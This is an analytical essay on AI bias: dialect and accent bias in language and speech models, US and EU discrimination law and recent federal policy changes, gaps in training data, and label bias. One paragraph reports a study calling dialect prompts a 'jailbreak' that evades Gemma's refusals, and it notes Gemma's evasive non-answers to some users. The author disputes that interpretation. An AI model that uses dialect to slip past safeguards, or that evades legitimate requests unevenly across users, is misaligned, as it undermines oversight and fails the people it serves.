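Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University extended the method to housing. They gave ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, 260 groups of sentences in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models rated each speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, producing more than half a million scores, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). The models associated different language varieties with different stereotypes.

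Including the Nigerian varieties helps show whether a model reacts to the speaker's presumed race or to the dialect's prestige, which the American varieties alone cannot show. A model that reacts to race should mark down even Nigerian Standard English, while one that reacts to prestige should mark down mainly Pidgin and the African American dialect. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in the interview *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary tests of a model's output would miss the bias because it lies in the word probabilities. That is a good reason to examine the probabilities, but it also means that a difference in the scores may not change the answer a landlord would receive.

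In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías of the University of Washington compared dialect with stated identity. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean male sales executive. In others, he didn't describe himself but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English) or Standard American English.

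Qwen never refused. Stating that the user was Black rather than White raised Gemma's probability of refusing by 7.5 percentage points. When the user gave no biography, writing in African American English instead of Standard American English changed it by only 0.6 points. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak". In their view, racial labels trigger safety filters that dialect evades.

Their own counts make that explanation doubtful. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses they classed as refusals were explicit policy refusals, and the White profile received the most of these, 15. Nearly all the rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 evasions to the self-described Black user, 116 to the user of African American English and 95 to the user of Standard American English, so it was not more compliant with African American English than with standard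 English. Leaving out the biography may explain much of the drop, although Singlish, with 16 evasions, seems to have had its own effect.

The answers also differed in tone. When the sentence was about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., users who said they were Black or Singaporean got mostly vague answers about "legal trouble", while those who wrote in dialect learned that he had been convicted of corruption. Haq and Saldías worry that dialect users receive content that is less filtered, but here the blunter answer was also more useful. The study does not contradict Hofmann and colleagues, because that team asked models to judge a speaker, while Haq and Saldías asked models to help one.

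Studies of speech models suggest that the effect of an accent depends on the task. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that 88% of paired comparisons for respectfulness ended in a tie, so the models were about equally polite to everyone. Helpfulness varied more, with one model averaging 0.59 points higher for a Southern British accent than for an Eastern European one, but another model had a gap between accents of only 0.14 points. In a separate test, where an AI judge picked the best and worst responses from each group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English.

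*VIBE* (2026), which used recordings of real speakers, found more accent bias when models gave advice (an average score of 8.25 on one collection of recordings) than when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). Accent had little effect on the multiple-choice questions in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026). One version of the speech model Voxtral answered between 78.75% and 80.5% of the English questions correctly across American, British and Indian voices, while changing the order of the answer options lowered its score by up to 5.25 points. A multiple-choice test therefore can't rule out accent bias in advice, where answers can vary more.

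### Is omission the lesser wrong?

Many people would be harsher on an employer who bars women than on a lender who has no data on immigrants. One argument for this view is that, in the lender's case, nobody intended the harm, the system made no hostile judgement, and nobody ended up worse off than before. This argument doesn't rest on the psychological preference for inaction, which would hardly apply here because building and deploying a classifier are actions.

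Omission is often unintentional, but that matters less when the harm is easy to foresee. For example, a lender that knows which people tend to leave few records can predict for whom its model will work poorly. Tucker argues that missing data can be just as harmful as overtly biased data, and regards exclusion as a structural feature of digital inequality, not a side effect of poor design.

A defender can accept all of that and still distinguish harm from wrongdoing. We blame a murderer more than a careless driver, even when both cause a death. This is a good reply when deciding how much to blame the lender. It carries less weight with a regulator who wants to prevent the harm, since the rejected applicant needs the loan just as much in either case.

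The premise about hostile judgement also has some force. Any woman who learns that an employer has a rule against women can infer that the employer thinks less of her. A missing credit score is not insulting in that way, and the defender can add that "unknown" is more honest than a false bad score and easier to correct, because the applicant can supply rent receipts or a foreign credit record. But it is easier to correct only if the lender tells her what is missing and accepts the extra evidence. If the lender's software rejects every applicant without a score, she gets the same answer as someone with a bad score, and perhaps has less chance to challenge it. The premise also does not excuse covert bias, where a model can associate a speaker with "lazy" without any mention of race.

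Whether anyone ends up worse off depends on what the model is compared with. The immigrant had no loan before the bank used the model and still has none. But suppose loan officers used to review applicants without a credit history and approved 40 out of every 100. If the bank replaces the officers with a model that cannot score these applicants and rejects them all, 40 out of every 100 lose loans they would have received. The skin classifier can do more direct damage, because a patient wrongly told that a mole is harmless may put off seeing a doctor.

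Omission is easier to defend when the system is a new service that replaces nothing. Suppose a town has no dermatologist, and a skin-disease classifier works well only for light-skinned patients. Banning it until it works for everyone would hurt light-skinned patients without helping anyone else. That is a strong reason to allow some incomplete systems, as long as the clinic doesn't use the classifier on patients for whom it is unreliable and tells them why. Even then, the developers may owe the excluded patients a better product, particularly if public money paid for the first one.

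The argument is therefore strongest when nobody could easily have foreseen the omission and the service is new, with limits that are clear to its users. It fails when an institution knows about the gap, withdraws the older service and treats missing data as a reason to refuse.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes types of discrimination mainly by intent. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* explains that courts recognise disparate treatment, in which decisions intentionally disadvantage a protected group, and disparate impact, in which neutral-looking practices have discriminatory effects. Discrimination can be intentional without being malicious. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled against a battery maker that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, even though the company said it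 wanted to protect their future children.

Disparate-impact cases under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, have traditionally had three steps, summarised in Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026). First, the worker shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

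For the statistical step, US agencies have long used the rule of thumb that a group's selection rate suggests a problem if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer accepts 50% of one group and 30% of another, the ratio is 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold.

The rule against women is disparate treatment. The résumé filter is a typical case of disparate impact, unless the employer chose it to keep women out. The skin classifier and the credit model could also count as neutral practices with unequal effects, but those claims are harder to make. Being a recent immigrant is not in itself a protected characteristic under the main US discrimination laws, so the credit applicant would have to show a disparity by, for example, national origin. The lender could reply that it needs some evidence that borrowers will repay.

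EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Other directives apply similar definitions to sex and, in employment, to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

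In EU law, the line between direct and indirect discrimination depends on the ground for the treatment rather than on intent, so using a proxy can count as direct discrimination. In the *Dekker* case of 1990, the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. A court might reason similarly about a filter that penalises women's colleges. The skin classifier and the credit model would more naturally raise questions of indirect discrimination, and the company could try to justify using them.

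### US federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but by late 2026 agencies had changed many of the rules and practices within their control.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the office argued that liability based on effects alone pushes employers towards race-based decisions. In its view, disparate-impact law covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The worker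 would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and identify a less problematic alternative that works equally well. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines for review.

Other agencies changed their rules under Title VI, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its regulations (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July. According to Ma (*Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), it will no longer treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination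 is intentional. The health department had issued its own final rule by October (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, abandoned disparate-impact cases in August. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the commission believes such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

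Supporters of these changes are reasonably concerned that an employer who fears liability for any disparity may start choosing people by race to avoid one. But a test of intent is poorly suited to learned bias, because the résumé filter has no intentions and its developers may not have known what it had learned. Under the new approach, a rejected applicant would probably need evidence that the employer knew about the bias and kept the filter anyway.

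Workers can still sue employers over disparate impact because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's reading. The changes under Title VI matter more for people harmed by a hospital's or a school's software. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over unintended disparate effects, so they depended on the agencies that have now withdrawn their rules.

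## Why groups are missing from the data and what that does to accuracy

Most gaps in training data come from earlier choices about whom to photograph, whom to enrol in a medical study and whose writing to publish, and from the rules developers later use to select from that material.

### How groups drop out of the record

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) notes that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. It also describes how researchers build large collections of faces by running a face-detection program over photographs from the web and keeping the faces it finds. If the program misses dark-skinned faces more often, the missed faces never enter the training data of systems that use the collection. One standard collection, made up of celebrity photographs, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white.

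Clinical trials have also long been unrepresentative, and medical image collections seldom record patients' skin types. In 2021 David Wen and colleagues reviewed public collections of skin-cancer images and found a recorded skin type for only 2,436 of 106,950 images. Of those 2,436 images, ten came from people with the second-darkest of the six skin types on dermatologists' standard scale, and one came from a person with the darkest.

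Most images on the web come from countries where many people post them. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated where the photographs in two popular collections, ImageNet and Open Images, came from. They could identify the country for only some of the images, about 2 million of 9 million in Open Images. Of the images they could place, the United States supplied 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images, while China supplied 1% in each and India about 2%. India had roughly 18% of the world's people, so its representation ratio in ImageNet was about 0.12.

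The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images of things such as bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the Indian bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour. The test may understate the problem. The participants used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so weddings that a classifier could not recognise at all might never have appeared.

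Languages are represented just as unevenly. In its 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta reported that English made up 89.7% of the model's pre-training data, while German, the next most common language it identified, made up 0.17%. Sign languages are almost absent from web text because people rarely write them down. A guide to AI and disability from inclusivedesign.ca gives Mexican and Jamaican Sign Language as examples of languages whose users may have no working tools.

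### African American Language in web text

A dialect can be scarce even within a well-represented language. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured how much African American Language, its term for African American English, appears in 12 open collections of pre-training text. It used a classifier to count the documents most likely to be in the dialect. Their share ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in its successor, RedPajama-v2. In FineWeb-Edu, a baseline limited to educational text, the share was 0.0009%.

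These figures are rough. The 0.18% is an estimate from a sample, and the counts printed beside it (684,099 of about 176 million documents) work out at 0.39%. The classifier, built from tweets, also made many false identifications. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4, a widely used web collection. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts the classifier had given a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the texts without them were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The right share is also unclear, since many speakers of the dialect write mostly in standard English.

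Part of the shortage comes from filtering. The creators of C4 deleted every page containing a word from a block list. By Deas and colleagues' counts, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American Language. They also tested 16 automatic filters that developers use to select text by language, toxicity or quality, and 13 gave the dialect lower scores than White Mainstream English.

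The choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation in African American Language than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are available online. The web text that is available often doesn't reflect how people speak. About 12% of the C4 documents classified as African American Language overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Of the texts in which the annotators saw features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some of these were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. The annotators also rated about a quarter of the texts as stereotyped or harmful, but their agreement on this was no better than chance.

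### How a small share lowers accuracy

Suppose a learning algorithm has to choose between two rules. Rule A is right for 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority. Rule B is right for 85% of the majority and 90% of the minority. If the minority's share of the data is m, the overall accuracies are:

accuracy of A = 0.95 × (1 − m) + 0.60 × m = 0.95 − 0.35m

accuracy of B = 0.85 × (1 − m) + 0.90 × m = 0.85 + 0.05m

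| Minority's share of the data | Rule A | Rule B | The algorithm picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.25% | 85.25% | A |
| 25% | 86.25% | 86.25% | Either |
| 40% | 81% | 87% | B |

When the minority makes up 5% of the data, the algorithm picks A, even though A is 30 points less accurate than B for the minority and only 10 points more accurate for the majority. It picks B only when the minority exceeds 25% of the data. Collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions would not change the choice, because A's overall accuracy would still be eight points higher.

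A more flexible model could avoid the compromise by applying A to the majority and B to the minority. With a 5% minority, it would be right 94.75% of the time, which beats either rule alone. But the features must distinguish the cases where each rule applies, and the model needs enough minority examples to learn B. In a dataset of 200 people, a 5% minority has ten members, so one unusual person changes a rule's measured accuracy for that group by ten points. For a flexible model, the number of minority examples can therefore matter more than their share.

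The gap does no harm where one rule suits both groups. If A were also right for 95% of the minority, it would beat B whatever the minority's share, and the minority would lose nothing by being rare or absent. Shankar and colleagues found that their classifiers' scores for some kinds of image were similar across countries. They took this as a sign that the training data represented those categories better, but the things pictured may instead look much the same everywhere. A shared pattern might also explain why removing a group from the training data barely changed fairness in some experiments.

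### The Gender Shades audit

In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as male or female. Because existing test sets included so few dark-skinned women, they built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist labelled the skin types, and dark-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set.

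The programs' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, which hid large differences between groups. The table also shows how much the gap between the best- and worst-served groups had narrowed by a second audit in August 2018.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for the best-served group, 2017 | Gap in 2017 (points) | Gap in 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% (lighter-skinned men) | 20.8 | 1.5 |
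| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% (darker-skinned men) | 33.8 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% (lighter-skinned men) | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Photo quality might have explained the differences, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, because its photographs were consistent and its politicians' skin types varied most. The pattern was the same, and every mistake Microsoft's program made there involved a dark-skinned woman.

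But dark skin alone cannot be the cause. The Face++ program made fewer errors on dark-skinned men (0.7%) than on light-skinned women (6.0%). Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that dark skin may be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data. They could not verify this because the companies did not disclose what data they had used.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) audited the three companies' systems a second time, after each company had released a new version. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 points, and lighter-skinned men had lost no accuracy, so the companies had not traded one group's accuracy for another's. The companies implied in their statements that more varied training data was responsible, but they published too little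 to rule out other changes.

Being named in the first audit probably helped reduce companies' error rates. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for darker-skinned women in 2018, although nobody knows how their earlier versions would have scored. The results also depended on which cases the testers counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its new program, counting only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%.

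### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition, unlike guessing someone's gender, compares photographs to establish identity. A system can fail to match two photographs of the same person, a false negative, or match photographs of two different people, a false positive. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of continuing tests by the US standards agency, traces these errors to different causes. False negatives depend strongly on image quality and can increase when photographs of dark-skinned people are underexposed. False positives also occur with good photographs, and underrepresentation in the training data can make them more common for some groups. More varied training data might therefore reduce false positives without fixing the errors caused by poor lighting.

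In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In slides, NIST's Grother shows that one developer's algorithms became much more accurate between 2017 and 2026, but he also warns about the continued use of old algorithms. In age estimation from faces, differences between demographic groups are shrinking in the newest programs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

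British police's use of face recognition is an example of the risk from old algorithms. Their software compares images of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software they were using, made by Cognitec. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive rates as 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. In 1,000 searches for people whose photographs are not in the database, the software would wrongly suggest someone about 99 times if the people were Black women and less than once if they were white.

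These rates apply to a setting that accepts weaker matches. Police could have used a stricter one, but Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied against a more accurate version because it produced fewer potential suspects. Police were also using a 2020 version of the software, which Cognitec had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Whatever role training data played originally, the bias lasted partly because of decisions by the police and the government.

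The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But a UK Parliament committee inferred from a minister's reply that police outside a pilot scheme were still using the old one. In November 2026 police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that some investigators did not know they needed further evidence before acting on a match.

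### Disability as the hard case

Adding faces to the training data can help when members of a missing group share patterns that a model can learn, but disabled people often have few such patterns in common. The human rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening explains in *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that international law treats disability as the result of a long-term impairment interacting with barriers in society. The same impairment may therefore matter a lot in one building or job and hardly at all in another. Developers often use health records as a proxy for disability, but these records describe impairments and contain little information about barriers.

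In an online test that most applicants finish in ten minutes, disabled applicants who dictate their answers might take five minutes, and those who select each letter with a switch might take fifteen. If the two groups are the same size, their combined average is ten minutes, like everyone else's. A developer who checks only the average would see no difference, but software that treats unusual times as a sign of cheating would flag all of these disabled applicants. Even a dataset with 1,000 disabled people might contain only five who use a particular device in a particular way.

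Guo and colleagues, quoted by Duell-Piening, warned in 2019 that AI techniques may overlook such people as outliers even when the data includes them. A developer might delete the five records as errors, or a model might fit the common cases and ignore the rare ones. Raising disabled people's total share of the data might not help, because the added people might differ from those five as much as the majority does.

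Generative systems have related problems. The guide from inclusivedesign.ca notes that image generators often leave out assistive devices even when asked to depict disability. It also warns that résumé-writing tools may suggest removing career gaps, which would hide any medical leave. Its proposed remedies include benchmarks for how AI systems represent disability and public funding for sign-language models developed in poorer countries.

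### Collecting more data and its costs

In the two-rule example, a developer with 950 majority records and 50 minority records would need 267 more minority records before B overtook A. Counting each of the existing 50 records seven times would also be enough, but it would add no information about people who differ from those 50. Either way, accuracy for the majority would fall from 95% to 85%. The developer would do better to use the new records to train a model that can learn both rules, which is a stronger reason for collecting them than balance for its own sake.

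Collecting new data can also harm the people it describes. After the first Gender Shades audit, IBM built a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs, though the people who uploaded them could not have agreed to this use. More accurate recognition may not benefit everyone in the pictures. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that a group can be rare in test sets and still be a frequent target of police searches. African Americans were more likely than others to be the subject of such searches, so they are most at risk from false matches, but they would also face more of the surveillance that a better system makes possible.

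Deas and colleagues similarly warn that collecting more African American Language without its speakers' consent could expose private information or spread further caricatures of how they talk. They also cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White Mainstream English. People may want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it.

Duell-Piening adds that disabled people risk being re-identified. Someone with a rare condition may be recognisable even without a name, particularly if the record also includes their migration background or sexual orientation. Researchers have shown that personal data can sometimes be extracted from trained models, and unusual details may be at greater risk. People may also be coerced into disclosing a disability because they need an essential service. Many have good reasons to keep such information private,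 so a complete dataset would probably require overriding their wishes.

In 2026, EU legislators were negotiating changes to the rules on sensitive data, and human rights bodies feared that the changes would legitimise collecting much more of it. Duell-Piening argues that developers cannot claim to need the data if having it would not remove the bias. This is a good argument against collecting disability records in bulk to train models, but it is less convincing against collecting them for tests, which need some record of who is disabled.

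Testing usually requires far less data than training. Buolamwini and Gebru found error rates of 20.8% to 34.7% using photographs of only about 270 dark-skinned women, all politicians with public portraits. A developer could realistically ask a few hundred people for their consent and pay them. For people with rare impairments, even a test of that size may be impossible. Duell-Piening mentions Wald's proposal to personalise systems instead of classifying people. In the online test, for example, an applicant who uses a switch could set her own time limit, and the software would not need earlier data from anyone like her.

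## When groups are present but the labels are skewed

A model can treat a group badly even when the group is well represented in the training data, because the outcomes recorded for its members are wrong. This label bias often arises because developers cannot observe the outcome they care about, so they train the model on a stand-in. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives two common examples. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but they have records only of arrests and convictions. Hospitals want to know who will be ill, but often have only spending records.

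Researchers sometimes call the stand-in a "proxy", which can be confusing because they also use that word for features, such as postcodes, that reveal a person's group. A model trained on biased labels needs such features to single out a group.

### Why deleting the group column is not enough

In the earlier example, managers approved 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women. Suppose the developer deletes the gender column before training. One remaining feature, a past part-time job, appears on the CVs of 80 of the women and 20 of the men. The managers ignored this feature when they made their decisions.

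Among the 100 applicants with a part-time job, the managers approved 24 women and 12 men, so the model's best-fitting score for this group is 0.36. Among the other 100, they approved 6 women and 48 men, so the score is 0.54. Women now average about 0.40 and men about 0.50. Deleting the column has reduced the gap from 30 points to 11, but the model also gives lower scores to the 20 men who once worked part-time. If 95 women and 5 men had listed a part-time job on their CVs, the gap would still be 24 points. Real data usually contains many such features, and a model can combine them.

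Amazon's engineers ran into this problem with an experimental recruiting tool, as Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. In 2014 they set out to build software that would rate applicants from one to five stars. They created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

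Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further than those sources, stating that the model did find other proxies. It also treats the case as historical bias, which assumes that the data was accurate. That is hard to confirm without knowing what outcome Amazon trained the models to predict. If they were trained to predict past hiring decisions, the labels may have been biased, but the shortage of women's CVs could also have contributed to the problem.

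The tool had other faults, including a tendency to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

A study of health care software shows label bias much more clearly, because the researchers could see the system's inputs, label and predictions, and what later happened to the patients. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who needs them most. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

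*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The tool's inputs were a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

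The scores predicted costs almost equally well for the two groups. Black patients in the top 5% went on to cost an average of $35,541, and White patients $34,059. But the scores were badly skewed as a measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

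The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, childcare, mistrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices could all reduce the care people receive. A model that predicts costs accurately must therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. More records of Black patients would not have helped, because they would have shown the same low spending.

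To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at that cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is an ideal that better software may not reach, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the software was meant to predict.

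A second experiment gives a more realistic idea of what changing the label can do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, again leaving out race, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
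| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The model trained on illness was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. The original label was a reasonable business choice, and many other developers had made the same one.

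After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted costs, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since the test measured health and the new label included it. The remaining gap may be larger than 7,758 because chronic conditions are recorded only when a doctor diagnoses them, and Black patients at the hospital in the study had fewer outpatient visits despite being sicker.

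Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

### When an accurate feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding an informative feature can make a model worse when its labels are biased. Imagine two people with three past arrests each. One lives where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other where only a tenth do. The first person's record suggests about 6 offences and the second person's about 30, so the first seems less likely to offend again. But any new offence by the first person is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained on arrests can therefore use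 the neighbourhood to raise the first person's score when it should lower it.

The paper gives a condition for leaving a feature out. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the stand-in, Z the feature in question and X the other features. The developer should drop Z if, among people with the same X, it is related to the two outcomes in opposite directions:

sign of Cov(Y, Z | X) = −(sign of Cov(Y′, Z | X))

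Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that dropping Z under this condition never increases the average squared error on the true outcome if the prediction is linear in Z.

Applying the rule is harder because it requires knowing the true outcome. The researchers tested it on 25,918 felony arrests from a US county, but had to simulate how much people actually offended. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same number of arrests. It hurt when they assumed that people in those areas offended more, by a large enough margin. It is impossible to tell from the arrest data alone which assumption is right.

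### The 2025 comparison of missing people and wrong labels

These cases show that label bias can do serious harm, but comparing it with underrepresentation requires experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran such experiments on five tabular datasets about people or places and two medical image datasets. They never gave the models the group column as an input.

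For each dataset, the researchers set aside a test set, then altered only the data used to train and tune the models. To simulate underrepresentation, they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. To simulate label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels, such as "high income" or "disease present", to negative. They trained each model ten times and measured the equal opportunity gap on the test set.

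The table gives the average gaps for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the five tabular datasets and for neural networks on the images. Adult, which comes from the 1994 US census, appears twice because the researchers compared people once by gender and once by marital status.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | No damage | 80% of group deleted | Whole group deleted | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
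|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Compas (reoffending), African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime (local crime rates), non-white | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German (credit), aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
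| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

On the Adult data, deleting 80% of the women barely changed the gap between men and women. Flipping the labels of one in five high-earning women more than doubled the gap to 0.21, the same gap that resulted from deleting every woman. The model identified 40% of high-earning women, down from 53%.

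A modest number of wrong labels can change many more predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 women with a certain education and job have high incomes. Flipping 20% of their positive labels leaves 48 labelled as high-income, so the model's score for these women falls from 0.60 to 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model now predicts a low income for all 100. If the researchers instead deleted 80 of the women at random, about 12 of the remaining 20 would have high incomes, and the score would stay near 0.60.

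### How strong proxies direct the damage

A model can single out women for lower scores only if the other features reveal who is a woman. Ceccon and colleagues measured this by training a second model to guess the group from those features. The second model's sAUC is the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An sAUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

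The score for gender in the Adult data was 0.93, which is unsurprising because another column records whether someone is a husband or a wife. For chest X-rays it was nearly 1. The scores for race were only 0.69 in Compas and 0.68 in Folktables, and in those two datasets flipped labels had no statistically significant effect on the gap.

The wrong labels still did harm when the proxies were weak. When all African American defendants who did not reoffend were mislabeled as reoffenders in the Compas training data, the model correctly cleared only 7% of such defendants, down from 68%. For white defendants, the figure fell from 85% to 22%. The gap hardly changed because the model could not separate the groups well, so it predicted reoffending much more often for both.

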